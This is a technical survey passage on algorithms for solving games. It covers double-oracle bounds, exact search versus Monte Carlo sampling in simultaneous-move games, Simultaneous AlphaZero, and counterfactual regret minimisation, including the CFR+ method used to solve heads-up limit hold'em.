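The plain solver in these experiments doesn't store the values of positions, so it evaluates the whole tree of seven-card Goofspiel, which has 32 million positions. When the players play for points, only 3,431 of these are distinct, about 1 per cent as many as the combination evaluates. At the plain solver's speed of roughly 3,500 positions per second, storing values would probably reduce its time from over 2.5 hours to a few seconds.

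With a random prize order, the fastest solvers in the comparison solved games with at most six cards, but Rhoads and Bartholdi had already solved the 13-card game for points by storing values.

Storage would probably save a great deal of time in two other games as well:

- In the pursuit game, a position consists of the locations of three pieces and the number of moves left. On a 5 × 5 grid with six moves, there are at most 25³ × 6 = 93,750 positions. The plain solver handles about 1,000 per second, so with storage it would need about a minute and a half, compared with just under three minutes for the combination.
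- In Oshi-Zumo, only the players' remaining coins and the wrestler's location matter. With 18 coins and nine squares there are at most 19² × 9 = 3,249 positions, yet the combination takes about an hour when playing for the win and almost three when playing for distance.

These are estimates, because the experiments did not include that comparison. They suggest that much of the reported speed-up in these games comes from avoiding repeated work that a solver with storage would also avoid. Storage should help less in Tron, where the walls show much of the route the players took, and not at all in the random games, where positions never repeat. The results for those two games are therefore better evidence of how much work pruning itself can save.

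The Goofspiel baseline is also weak because it keeps searching after one player is certain to win and evaluates the forced last round. The plain solver of Saffidine and colleagues skips both and took 247 seconds with seven cards. The combination took just under three minutes. The two times are not directly comparable because the machines and programs differ, but the plain solver's time makes the fifty-fold improvement look less impressive.

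In 2013, Bošanský and colleagues listed storing positions and better move ordering as possible improvements to their solver. Better move ordering reduced the combination's time by about 40 per cent in the pursuit game.

### When each addition is a plan for the whole game

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle in 2003, before it was used inside backward induction. They tested it on a game in which one player tries to cross an area undetected by the other's sensors, and it reduced the computation from several hours to tens of seconds (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014, *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*).

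On a single table with m rows and n columns, the double oracle needs at most m + n − 1 rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one move. Researchers also apply it to multi-stage games by treating each complete plan as one move. The bound then depends on the number of plans, which can be exponential in the size of the game.

Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that the number of rounds can be exponential. One of their examples is easy to solve by backward induction. Chance selects one of k small tables, both players see which one, and each chooses 0 or 1. One table is matching pennies, in which player one wins if the choices match. In every other table, player one wins unless player one chooses 0 and player two chooses 1. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

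Player one should mix equally in matching pennies and always choose 1 in the other tables, for an expected payoff of 1 − 1/k. Backward induction finds this strategy by solving k two-by-two tables. A double oracle on complete plans can take at least 2^(k−1) rounds, which is more than 500,000 with 20 tables.

This happens because many plans are equally good responses. If player one always chooses 1, player two can win only at matching pennies, by choosing 0 there. Player two's choices in the other k − 1 tables make no difference, so 2^(k−1) plans tie. With unlucky tie-breaking, a solver adds these plans one at a time without getting closer to equilibrium.

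That example requires particular starting plans and the worst possible choice at every tie. Zhang and Sandholm prove exponential bounds under several sets of assumptions. In the table below, a "tree" is a game in which every position has only one history, and a "restricted equilibrium" is an equilibrium of the game limited to the plans found so far.

| Type of game | Starting plans | Ties between restricted equilibria | Ties between best responses |
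|---|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum, position visible, exact solution only** | Any | Any choice | Any choice |
| **Zero-sum, position hidden** | Random | No ties | No ties |
| **Zero-sum, position visible** | Random | No ties | Worst choice |
| **General-sum tree, position hidden** | Worst choice | Worst choice | Any choice |
| **Zero-sum tree, position visible** | Worst choice | Worst choice | Worst choice |

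The game in the first row is a k-stage version of matching pennies in which one player tries to guess the other's string of k bits. Every exact equilibrium uses an exponential number of plans, so no way of breaking ties can avoid this. Approximating an equilibrium is much easier, and the double oracle gets within ε after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. The results in the other rows also apply to approximate equilibria, even though each of those games has an equilibrium that uses only one or two plans per player.

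The result for hidden positions is the strongest of these because it involves no ties. The players build numbers from 0 to 2^k − 1 one bit at a time without seeing each other's bits. The larger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is larger by exactly one. Both players should choose the largest number. But if the largest number found so far is 50, a best response is never more than 51, because 51 and all higher numbers beat every number found so far, but only 51 wins 2 points against 50 instead of 1. The largest number the double oracle has found therefore rises by at most one per round, and with random starting plans the expected number of rounds is proportional to 2^k.

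For trees, the bounds depend on unfavourable ties. Nobody has shown whether a tree can take exponentially many rounds without all of these worst-case assumptions. Zhang and Sandholm also consider adding a best response only if it improves the payoff by at least a fixed amount. This rules out their zero-sum tree example, in which player two keeps adding plans that don't improve the payoff, but leaves their other bounds unchanged.

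In practice, the double oracle usually needs only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in very large games. A related method, the Range of Skill algorithm, had a similar gap between theory and practice. It approximately solved a simplified poker game in 298 rounds, but *On Range of Skill* (Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen, 2008) showed that the best known upper limit on its rounds for that game was at least 294,000. The paper also showed that this limit can be almost exponential in the size of the game tree, though this doesn't prove that the algorithm ever needs that many rounds.

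A solver can avoid the exponential number of plans by adding pieces smaller than a whole plan. Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues add sequences of moves and solve each restricted game in the sequence form, so the number of rounds is at most polynomial in the size of the tree. *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) describes an approximate method that uses at most as many restricted games as there are information sets. Both methods also work when information stays hidden after a stage.

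Other researchers still add complete plans but don't solve each restricted game exactly. An earlier method, Online Double Oracle, learns from repeated play how often to use each plan, and resets the probabilities to equal values when it adds a new one. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new plan the weight it would have earned if it had been available from the start. It calculates this weight from the plan's payoff against the opponent's average strategy so far, without replaying earlier rounds. In tests that included poker and four-card Goofspiel, a version that gives less weight to the past often reached lower exploitability in the same number of rounds. The theoretical guarantee covers only deviations to plans the solver has already found, and it weakens as the number of those plans grows.

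## One second per move: exact search against sampling

The exact solvers compared in 2016 sometimes ran for hours or days, but a program that plays matches has to choose each move within a fixed time, even if the game is far too large to solve. Bošanský and colleagues also tested this case, giving each program one second per move in games such as 13-card Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo with 50 coins per player. They ran their fastest exact solver, which combines the double oracle with serialised bounds, against four methods that sample possible continuations of the game. The exact solver was far ahead in games small enough to solve, but with one second per move, its win rate in Goofspiel was only about 26 per cent against three of the four samplers.

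### Searching to a limited depth

When a game is too large to solve completely, an exact solver can choose a move by looking only a few stages ahead, as chess programs do. It treats the positions d stages ahead as endings, estimates their values with a formula, and solves the shortened game exactly. The result is an equilibrium of the shortened game, so its quality in the full game depends on how accurate the estimates are.

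The depth a solver can reach in one second isn't known in advance, so it searches one stage ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. This is called *iterative deepening*. A search to depth d also solves the next position to depth d − 1, so after both players have moved, the solver can often start its next search at depth d. If pruning skipped the position the players reached, the solver starts again from depth one.

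In Goofspiel, the search can't look far ahead. The first move of the 13-card game has 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of bids. Each pair leaves 12 possible next prizes, and each of those has 144 pairs of bids. Without pruning, looking two stages ahead therefore means estimating 292,032 positions, and looking three stages ahead means estimating 389 million.

The estimates therefore matter a great deal. For Goofspiel, Bošanský and colleagues used

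estimate = tanh( r · (h₁ − h₂) / (h₁ + h₂) ),

where h₁ and h₂ are the total values of the cards in the two hands and r is the share of the total prize value still to come. The function tanh keeps the result between −1, a loss, and 1, a win. If one player is already certain to win, the program uses the true result, but otherwise the formula ignores the points already won. Suppose player one wins the king by bidding a king against a queen. The hands are then worth 78 and 79, and the estimate is about −0.005. The formula rates player one as slightly behind, despite a lead of 13 points and an almost equal hand.

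The formula for Tron counts the squares that each player can reach before the other, which predicts the winner much better. Bošanský and colleagues chose formulas of different quality to see how much the exact solver depends on them.

### Monte Carlo tree search with simultaneous moves

*Monte Carlo tree search* estimates the value of moves by simulating many games from the current position. It keeps a tree of positions in memory, which at first contains only the current one. Each simulation has four steps:

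1. At every position in the tree, a selection rule picks a move for each player, using the results of earlier simulations.
2. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position.
3. The program plays the rest of the game with random moves.
4. It records the result at every position in the tree that the simulation passed through.

Sampling needs no formula for evaluating unfinished positions, although a program can use one in place of the random moves. After the players move, the program keeps the part of the tree below the new position and continues from there.

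In a turn-taking game, one rule picks the move at each position. With simultaneous moves, each player has a separate rule, and neither rule sees the other's current choice. Bošanský and colleagues tested three such rules:

- **UCT** (upper confidence bounds applied to trees) picks the move a with the highest score X_a + C·√(ln n / n_a). Here X_a is the move's average result, n_a is how often the rule has picked it, and n is the number of visits to the position. The second term is a bonus for moves that the rule has rarely tried, and C sets its size. The final strategy plays each move as often as the rule picked it.
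- **Exp3** picks moves at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with each move's estimated total reward. It divides every result by the probability of the move that earned it, so a result of 1 from a move with probability 0.1 counts as 10. This makes up for the simulations in which the rule picked something else.
- **Regret matching** gives each move a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring negative regrets. With regrets of 3, 1 and −2, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. To estimate what the other moves would have earned, the rule uses the average result of each pair of moves so far.

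Exp3 and regret matching also make a uniformly random choice with a fixed probability, to keep exploring. Both output the average of the strategies they used, because the latest one may be far from equilibrium.

The fourth method, *online outcome sampling*, adapts counterfactual regret minimisation, a method for games with hidden information. It also uses regret matching, but it corrects for the probability of sampling the whole line of play instead of a single move. This correction makes its regret estimates right on average, but they vary widely because a line of play sampled once in 10,000 simulations can count thousands of times as much as a common one. Online outcome sampling is the only one of the four methods with a proven limit on how many simulations it needs to get close to equilibrium with high probability.

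### Why UCT does not reach equilibrium

In 2009, Shafiei, Sturtevant and Schaeffer used a biased version of rock, paper, scissors to show that UCT can fail even in a game with one stage:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −25 | 50 |
| **Paper** | 25 | 0 | −5 |
| **Scissors** | −50 | 5 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both players choose rock with probability 1/16, paper with 10/16 and scissors with 5/16. Against rock, this mixture earns 25 × 10/16 − 50 × 5/16 = 0 on average. It also averages 0 against paper and scissors, so the opponent cannot gain by favoring any move.

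Bošanský and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 100 million simulations. They measured the exploitability of the two strategies together, as the total that both players could gain by switching to best responses. When UCT broke ties in a fixed order, this error stayed between 0.5 and 0.8. When it chose at random between moves whose scores were less than 0.01 apart, the error fell to between 0.01 and 0.05. (The payoffs behind these figures are probably rescaled, since on the scale of the table even two players who mix equally have an error of 16.7.)

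A smaller table shows why such a minor change has so large an effect:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | −1 | 0 |

Both players should always choose their first move, because a beats b in every column and A is better for the column player in every row. Suppose both rules try the first move and then the second, which produces the pairs (a, A) and (b, B), both with payoff 0. All four moves now have the same average, so each rule picks whichever move it has tried less often, and if ties are broken in a fixed order, both switch at the same time. They alternate between (a, A) and (b, B) forever and never reach (a, B) or (b, A), the pairs that would show which move is better. Each player uses both moves equally often and could gain 1/2 by always choosing the first. If ties are broken at random, (a, B) soon occurs and gives the row player 1, the averages then differ, and both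 players settle on their first moves.

Breaking ties at random keeps the two rules from staying synchronized, but it doesn't make UCT converge to equilibrium in general. UCT's rule favors the single move with the best average payoff, whereas all the moves in an equilibrium mixture have the same expected payoff. Bošanský and colleagues found that in some games UCT came close to equilibrium and then oscillated without getting closer. Exp3 and regret matching reached a low error in biased rock, paper, scissors, and reducing exploration lowered it further.

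### When good rules at every position give a bad strategy

When two players choose moves in a single payoff table using rules whose average regret falls to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. This can fail in games with several stages. Kovařík and Lisý prove this with a game in which the row player opens with X, which ends the game with a payoff of 0, or Y, which leads to matching pennies. Matching pennies is worth 1/2 to the row player, who should therefore always open with Y.

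Suppose the results in matching pennies alternate between 1 and 0 each time the simulation gets there, and the opening moves repeat the pattern Y, X, X, Y:

| Simulation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opening move** | Y | X | X | Y |
| **Result** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **What Y would have earned** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third simulations, Y would have led to the next result in matching pennies, which is 0. The row player doesn't open with Y, so that 0 is still the next result in the fourth simulation. The rule therefore counts the same 0 three times and each 1 once. Its average for Y is 1/4, which the row player already earns, so the rule has no regret that would make it change. The rules in matching pennies have no regret either, since both players use each side of the coin half the time.

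Fixed patterns like these would have large regret against other opponents. Kovařík and Lisý therefore add random checks that make each rule switch to a safe method if its opponent leaves the pattern. The rules then have no long-run regret against any opponent, but when they play each other, their strategies stay more than 1/5 away from equilibrium.

The problem disappears if the search sends the average result of a subgame up the tree instead of the latest one. In the example, the average from matching pennies approaches 1/2, so the rule at the opening can detect that Y is better. Kovařík and Lisý prove that search with this change converges to equilibrium if the rules have no long-run regret and keep exploring every move. In *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (2013), Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues had proved a similar result for a slower version that takes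 averages of averages at each level.

The counterexample depends on rules that move in step with the results below them, which seems unlikely to happen by accident. In Kovařík and Lisý's experiments, Exp3 and regret matching came just as close to equilibrium without averaging as with it, and got there faster. Constant exploration also limits how close the strategies can get. In some ten-stage games, rules that choose at random 1 per cent of the time produce strategies that can't get closer than 0.1 to equilibrium.

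### With time to finish, exact search wins

Bošanský and colleagues first compared the methods on games small enough to solve. In Oshi-Zumo with ten coins per player and seven squares, the exact solver finished in 0.73 seconds. After 500 seconds, online outcome sampling still had an error of 0.29, regret matching slightly over 1, UCT 1.50, and Exp3 1.88, close to the game's maximum possible error of 2.

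Online outcome sampling ran about 190,000 simulations per second, about 95 million in total, for a game with only 258,060 positions. The exact solver benefits from the game's pure equilibrium, while the samplers have to keep trying up to ten other moves per player.

The samplers did better where there were fewer moves to explore. On a 5 × 6 Tron board, where each player has at most a few moves, online outcome sampling came very close to the exact solution within 300 seconds. Exp3 ended with an error of 0.02, regret matching with 0.05 and UCT with 0.68. In random games that require mixing in most positions, the four samplers' results were closer together. Online outcome sampling converged fastest in every game, but the exact solver always finished long before online outcome sampling got close to the solution. For solving a game, Bošanský and colleagues consider the samplers useful only for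 getting a rough approximation quickly.

### With one second per move, the order changes

The games used in the matches had between about 10^15 and 10^29 endings. The table shows the exact solver's win rate as a percentage, with a draw counting as half a win. Each figure comes from at least 1,000 matches and is accurate to within about three percentage points.

| Game | Against outcome sampling | Against regret matching | Against Exp3 | Against UCT |
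|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goofspiel, 13 cards, random order** | 26.6 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 36.0 |
| **Goofspiel, 13 cards, known order** | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 | 35.0 |
| **Random game, 5 moves, 15 stages** | 57.4 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 49.6 |
| **Tron, 13 × 13 grid** | 78.2 | 65.0 | 66.6 | 53.8 |
| **Tron, all programs use the formula** | 50.2 | 46.3 | 53.1 | 42.7 |
| **Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins, 7 squares** | 79.2 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 77.6 |
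| **Oshi-Zumo, all programs use the formula** | 63.0 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 11.8 |

The exact solver does badly in Goofspiel, where its formula is weak, and well in Tron and Oshi-Zumo, where the formula is good. Part of this advantage comes from the formula rather than exact search, because in most rows only the exact solver has one. When the samplers use the same formula instead of random moves, they match or overtake the exact solver in Tron, and in Oshi-Zumo UCT's win rate against it rises from 22 to 88 per cent.

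UCT has the weakest theoretical support of the four samplers but often gets the best results. Without the formula, it beats the other three in Oshi-Zumo, Tron and the random games. Few positions in Oshi-Zumo and Tron require mixing, and UCT quickly stops exploring when one move is clearly best. Regret matching is the strongest sampler in Goofspiel, where players have to mix throughout the game. Exp3 performs poorly in Oshi-Zumo because its computing time grows with the square of the number of moves. With 50 possible bids, it runs about 2,500 simulations per second, a tenth as many as the others.

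The pursuit game on a 10 × 10 grid favours the evader, so the programs differ most when they control the pursuers. UCT catches evaders controlled by itself or the other programs in 38 to 47 per cent of matches, the exact solver in 18 to 35 per cent, and online outcome sampling in 6 to 11 per cent.

Before obtaining these results, Bošanský and colleagues tuned each sampler's exploration setting separately for every game by playing test matches. The best setting for Exp3 ranged from 0.1 to 0.8, while the best settings for regret matching and online outcome sampling were always between 0.1 and 0.3. This narrower range is an advantage in an unfamiliar game, when there is no time for tuning.

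With five seconds per move instead of one, the samplers generally did better against the exact solver. The extra time lets a sampler run more simulations and improve its estimates, but it is rarely enough for the exact solver to search another stage. In Tron, however, the exact solver's lead over samplers without the formula grew.

### Why online outcome sampling falls behind in large games

Online outcome sampling has the best guarantee and the fastest convergence in small games, but it is the weakest sampler in Tron and the random games when it plays without a formula. The main reason is probably that its correction for rare lines of play makes its regret estimates noisy. In 13-card Goofspiel, the variance of these estimates at the opening position was between about 27,000 and 33,000, compared with 280 to 550 for regret matching. In five-card Goofspiel, the variance was only about 350,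 and the program could run 200,000 simulations per second to average out the noise, compared with about 13,000 in the 13-card game.

In Tron, the variance was only 20 to 40, but most simulations had no effect. If a simulation includes an exploratory move that the current strategy would never make, the correction gives its result zero weight at earlier positions. This happens often in a game of up to 83 moves, and only about 1,000 of the 12,000 simulations per second changed the regrets at the current position. Using the formula makes the simulations much shorter, and online outcome sampling then beats the three other samplers.

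Regret matching uses stored averages from the subgames, which may be biased, but it wastes fewer simulations. With only about ten thousand simulations, a small bias does less harm than a large variance. The guarantee for online outcome sampling applies to far more simulations than one second allows.

### Winning matches and being hard to exploit

A strategy with low exploitability does not necessarily win the most matches. Exploitability is a strategy's loss against the opponent best able to counter it, while its win rate depends on the mistakes of the opponents it actually plays. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy breaks even on average against everyone. Always choosing rock is as exploitable as possible, but it wins every round against someone who always chooses scissors.

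Something similar happened in Goofspiel. When the programs played for points with a known prize order, Exp3 did best against a player who bid at random, winning by 14.8 points on average, compared with 6.7 for the exact solver. But Exp3 lost to each of the other samplers.

Win rates do not always produce a consistent ranking either. When all programs use the formula in Tron, UCT has the best record against the exact solver, at 57 per cent, but beats none of the other samplers. Bošanský and colleagues conclude that closeness to equilibrium is not always a good guide to playing strength. We also can't infer from their match results how exploitable any of the programs was in the large games, where computing a best response would require searching the whole game.

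### Simultaneous AlphaZero

The matches show how much a program gains from a good estimate of unfinished positions, but someone has to write the formula for that estimate for each game. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, estimates positions with a neural network instead. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) extends this approach to two-player zero-sum games with simultaneous moves.

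Their network takes a position and returns an estimate of its value and a suggested mixed strategy for each player. When the search adds a position to its tree, it builds a table with an entry for every pair of moves. Each entry is the immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next position, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. To decide which pair of moves to explore, the program adds a bonus to each player's payoffs:

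bonus for moves i and j = c · P_ij · √N / (1 + N_ij)

Here c is a constant, P_ij is the probability of the pair under the network's two suggested strategies, N is the number of visits to the position, and N_ij is how often the search has tried that pair. The program solves each player's table with the bonuses included and samples a move from each solution. After the simulation returns, it updates the entry, solves the table again without the bonuses, and passes the resulting value up to the previous position. The samplers in the 2016 matches instead passed up the result of a single simulated game.

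Solving these tables by linear programming would take too long because the search must solve them repeatedly. Becker and Sunberg instead use a few rounds of regret matching, which they found much faster and almost as accurate. They also point out that linear programming often returns a pure strategy. It is better to keep trying moves that look slightly worse while the table entries are still estimates, though a pure strategy would be reasonable if they were exact.

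The program trains by playing against itself. After each batch of games, it adjusts the network so that the network's suggested strategies move closer to those the search found, and its value estimates move closer to the rewards the players later received. The updated network then guides the next round of searches.

Becker and Sunberg prove that if the network's values at depth D are wrong by at most δ, the value computed for the current position is wrong by at most γ^D · δ. With γ = 0.95 and a search ten stages deep, the error is at most 60 per cent of δ. In a game without discounting, such as Goofspiel, γ is 1 and the bound does not shrink with depth. The proof also assumes that the search covers every position down to depth D and solves every table exactly, but the program explores unevenly and solves the tables approximately. The proof bounds the error in the value but not the exploitability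 of the strategy.

A longer appendix also covers strategies, for a variant that passes average results up the tree, as Kovařík and Lisý proposed. Their bound on exploitability, d(d + 1)ε, then applies to the game being searched, where d is the number of stages and ε is the probability of random exploration. For five stages and 1 per cent exploration, the bound is 0.3 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is weak unless exploration is very rare.

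Becker and Sunberg tested the original program on two games and measured its results against best-responding opponents. In the first, an attacker tries to reach a circular goal before a defender intercepts it, and neither can turn on the spot. The payoff that the defender's network could guarantee rose steadily during training, while the attacker's stayed about the same. In the second, one satellite tries to keep another in view despite the Earth's shadow and the Sun's glare. The network's guaranteed payoff also improved with training in this game. In both games, searching before each move made the strategies less exploitable than using the network alone, and in the first game exploitability fell further as the number of simulations increased.

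These experiments measured what the 2016 matches did not, but they included no matches against UCT or the other samplers and covered only games without chance events. The program evaluates every pair of moves at each new position, so the number of evaluations rises quickly with the number of moves. Oshi-Zumo with 50 coins, for example, would require about 2,500 evaluations for the opening position alone.

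## Heads-up limit hold'em: accepting a near-equilibrium

With weeks of computing time instead of one second, regret matching can come very close to equilibrium in a game far too large to solve exactly. In January 2015, *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues) presented a strategy for two-player limit hold'em that loses less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand to the best possible opponent. Nobody had previously solved a nontrivial, competitively played game with hidden information.

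"Heads-up" means there are two players, and "limit" means the rules fix the size of every bet. Each player receives two private cards. There are four rounds of betting, and the dealer turns up three shared cards before the second round and one more before each of the last two. A bet is one big blind in the first two rounds and two big blinds in the last two, with at most four bets per round. The game has 3.16 × 10^17 possible states, which form 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Merging information sets that differ only in how the suits are labeled leaves 1.38 × 10^13.

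### Hidden moves and hidden cards

Poker players take turns, but private cards create information sets just as simultaneous moves do, and the cards can stay hidden until the end of the hand.

Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, shows why this rules out backward induction. Suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen. Folding loses one chip. Calling wins two chips against the jack and loses two against the king, so it earns 4q − 2 chips on average, where q is the probability that the first player has the jack. Calling is better than folding when q is above 1/4.

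The value of q depends on the first player's strategy, which the rules don't determine. If the first player always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability r, then q = r/(1 + r), which is above 1/4 when r is above 1/3. The second player's best reply depends on how often the first player bluffs, and the best amount of bluffing depends on how often the second player calls, so a solver can't finish the later decision before it starts on the earlier one. As Bowling and colleagues note, positions after the start of such a game don't have a unique value.

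The sequence-form linear program avoids this problem by solving for all decisions at once, but it needs too much memory for large games. In *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning*, Brown and Sandholm (2016) put the method's limit at about 10^8 nodes.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

In 2007, Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which applies regret matching separately at every information set. Both players start by choosing all actions with equal probability. Each iteration then has five steps, where σ is the current strategy, I an information set of player i, and a an action there:

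1. **Reach probabilities.** For every position h, multiply the probabilities of the moves that lead to it. Keep player i's own moves, π_i(h), separate from everyone else's, π_−i(h), which include the chance of the deal.
2. **Values.** Compute v(I, a) = Σ π_−i(h) · u(h, a), summing over the positions h in I. Here u(h, a) is player i's expected payoff if the game is at h, player i chooses a, and both players then follow their current strategies. The value of the whole information set is v(I) = Σ σ(I, a) · v(I, a), summing over the actions.
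3. **Regrets.** Add v(I, a) − v(I) to the running total R(I, a).
4. **Regret matching.** In the next iteration, play each action with probability R⁺(I, a) / Σ R⁺(I, b), where R⁺ is the regret if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all actions b at I. If no action has positive regret, play them all equally often.
5. **Averaging.** Add π_i(I) · σ(I, a) to a second running total. At the end, the probabilities of the actions at I are proportional to these totals.

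The values are called counterfactual because they leave out player i's own probability of reaching I, as if player i had tried to get there. The solver therefore keeps learning about actions in parts of the game that player i currently avoids. This prevents the failure that Kovařík and Lisý constructed for tree search, in which the rules in matching pennies updated only when the row player chose to enter that game. The average does include player i's own reach probability, because an iteration in which player i almost never reaches I should have little effect on how player i plays there.

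In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, every action has probability 1/2. When the second player holds the queen and faces a bet, the opponent has either the jack or the king. Each position has π_−i = 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, the probability of the deal times the probability of the bet. Calling is worth 2/12 − 2/12 = 0, folding is worth −1/12 − 1/12 = −1/6, and the current mixture is worth −1/12. The regret is therefore 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding, so in the next iteration the second player always calls with the queen.

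Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. Reducing each of them separately is therefore enough. After T iterations,

average regret of player i ≤ Δ · N_i · √A / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, N_i is the number of player i's information sets, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. If both players' average regrets are below ε, their average strategies form a 2ε-equilibrium. Making the bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many iterations.

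This bound is too loose to be useful for a game the size of limit hold'em. A player can lose at most 24 big blinds in a hand, so Δ is 48, and after 1,579 iterations the bound on the error exceeds 10^13 big blinds. Zinkevich and colleagues derive a tighter version for poker, but in practice researchers measure the error directly by computing a best response.

CFR needs memory proportional to the number of information sets, so it could handle much larger games than linear programming, though not yet the full game of limit hold'em. Zinkevich and colleagues grouped similar hands together, which left 5.73 × 10^7 information sets. Four processors ran two billion iterations, each on one sampled deal, in less than 14 days and reached an exploitability of 0.0022 big blinds per hand within this reduced game. Exploitability in the full game was much higher. One of the group's 2007 competition programs,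 also built with CFR, could lose almost 0.3 big blinds per hand to an opponent who used the distinctions between hands that it ignored.

### Three rounds of regret matching

Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, tested CFR on an uneven version of matching pennies:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −2 |
| **Tails** | −2 | 4 |

In equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 2/3, and the value of the game is 0. Each player has one information set, and play always reaches it, so only the regrets and the averages matter.

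In the first round, both players play heads and tails with equal probability. The row player would earn −0.5 on average by playing heads and 1 by playing tails, and earns 0.25 by mixing. The row player's regrets are therefore −0.75 for heads and 0.75 for tails. The column player's payoffs have the opposite sign, so the column player's regrets are 0.75 for heads and −0.75 for tails.

In the second round, the row player shows tails, the column player shows heads, and the row player loses 2. Heads would have won 1, so the row player's regret for heads rises by 3. The column player won 2 and would have lost 4 with tails, so the column player's regret for tails falls by 6. The third round follows in the same way:

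| Round | Row: probability of heads | Column: probability of heads | Row's regrets afterwards (heads, tails) | Column's regrets afterwards (heads, tails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.75, 0.75 | 0.75, −0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.25, 0.75 | 0.75, −6.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 3.00, −1.50 | 0.75, −6.00 |

After three rounds, the average probability of heads is 0.42 for the row player and 0.83 for the column player, still far from 2/3. In the next three rounds, both players always show heads. The column player loses 1 each time and would win 2 with tails, but these missed gains must first offset the earlier regret of −6 for tails, so the column player doesn't show tails again until round 7.

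### What CFR+ changes

This delay is what CFR+ removes. Oskari Tammelin, who had no university affiliation, described the algorithm in a short report, *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014). It replaces negative regrets with zero after every iteration:

Q(I, a) ← max( Q(I, a) + v(I, a) − v(I), 0 ).

With this change alone, the column player's total for tails is 0 after the second round of the example, instead of −6.75, and it is 1.2 after the third. The column player then shows tails with probability 0.62 in round 4, three rounds earlier than before.

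CFR+ differs from typical versions of CFR in three other ways. It goes through the whole tree in every iteration instead of sampling. It updates one player's strategy first, then updates the other's in response to the new strategy. It weights iteration t in proportion to t when averaging the strategies, so the poor early ones soon have little effect on the average. Tammelin and colleagues found that this weighting improves CFR+ but makes ordinary CFR worse.

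In the uneven matching pennies game, CFR needed 3,539 iterations to reduce exploitability to 0.001, and CFR+ needed 343. In random tables with 1,000 rows and columns, CFR+ reached 0.0001 after 331 iterations, while CFR hadn't reached it after 10,000.

The proven bound for CFR+ also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so it doesn't explain this difference. Tammelin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Ordinary regret compares a player's results with those of the best single action, but another form of regret compares them with those of a sequence of actions that switches k − 1 times. Regret matching may do badly by this second standard even with only one switch. With the reset, this regret is at most k times the usual bound, so the method adapts when the best action changes.

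Farina, Kroer and Sandholm found a gap in the original proof that CFR+ converges. The proof relied on a theorem that low regret for both players implies a near-equilibrium, but the theorem assumes that the players update at the same time, and CFR+ updates them in turn. *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates* (Burch, Moravcik and Schmid, 2018) gives a counterexample in a game where each player chooses 0 or 1 and the first player wins 1 from the second if both choose 1. Suppose both players switch between 0 and 1 together. The first player has zero regret, since always choosing 1 would win equally often. The second player's updates use the first player's next choice, which never matches the second player's current one, so the second player appears never to lose and also has zero regret. But both average strategies choose 0 and 1 equally often, so when the players use them, the second player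 loses an average of 1/4 per round and could avoid this by always choosing 0.

Burch and colleagues showed that the error bound for alternating updates has one extra term, which depends on how much each of the first player's new strategies improves on the previous one. They also proved that regret matching, with or without the reset, never produces a new strategy that does worse than the previous one against the opponent's current strategy. The extra term therefore can't increase the error, and the original bound holds.

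### Nine hundred core-years

The regrets and average strategy for limit hold'em would take 262 TB at four bytes per number. The cluster had 200 computers, each with 1 TB of disk and 32 GB of memory, so even its combined 200 TB of disk was too small.

Bowling and colleagues therefore compressed the numbers. They scaled each one and dropped the fractional part. They also arranged similar hands next to each other, so that the program could predict each number from earlier ones and store only the error. CFR+ makes compression easier because many of its regrets are exactly zero, and because it works through the whole tree in order instead of jumping to random places. Compression reduced the space needed for the regrets by a factor of about 13. It accounts for only part of the fall from 262 TB to 10.9 TB, because the final total also leaves out the average strategy.

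Dropping the fractional parts limits how accurate the solution can become. Tammelin and colleagues tried 11 scaling factors on Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game designed for research, and four were too coarse to reach the target accuracy within 2,000 iterations.

Bowling and colleagues divided the work by cutting the game after the second betting round. The betting can go 63 ways up to that point, and there are 1,755 different sets of three shared cards, so there are 110,565 subgames. One computer handled the start of the game and sent each subgame the players' probabilities of reaching it with each pair of private cards. The other 199 computers updated the regrets in the subgames and sent back values. With these probabilities, the subgames can be updated separately once per iteration, though they can't be solved separately.

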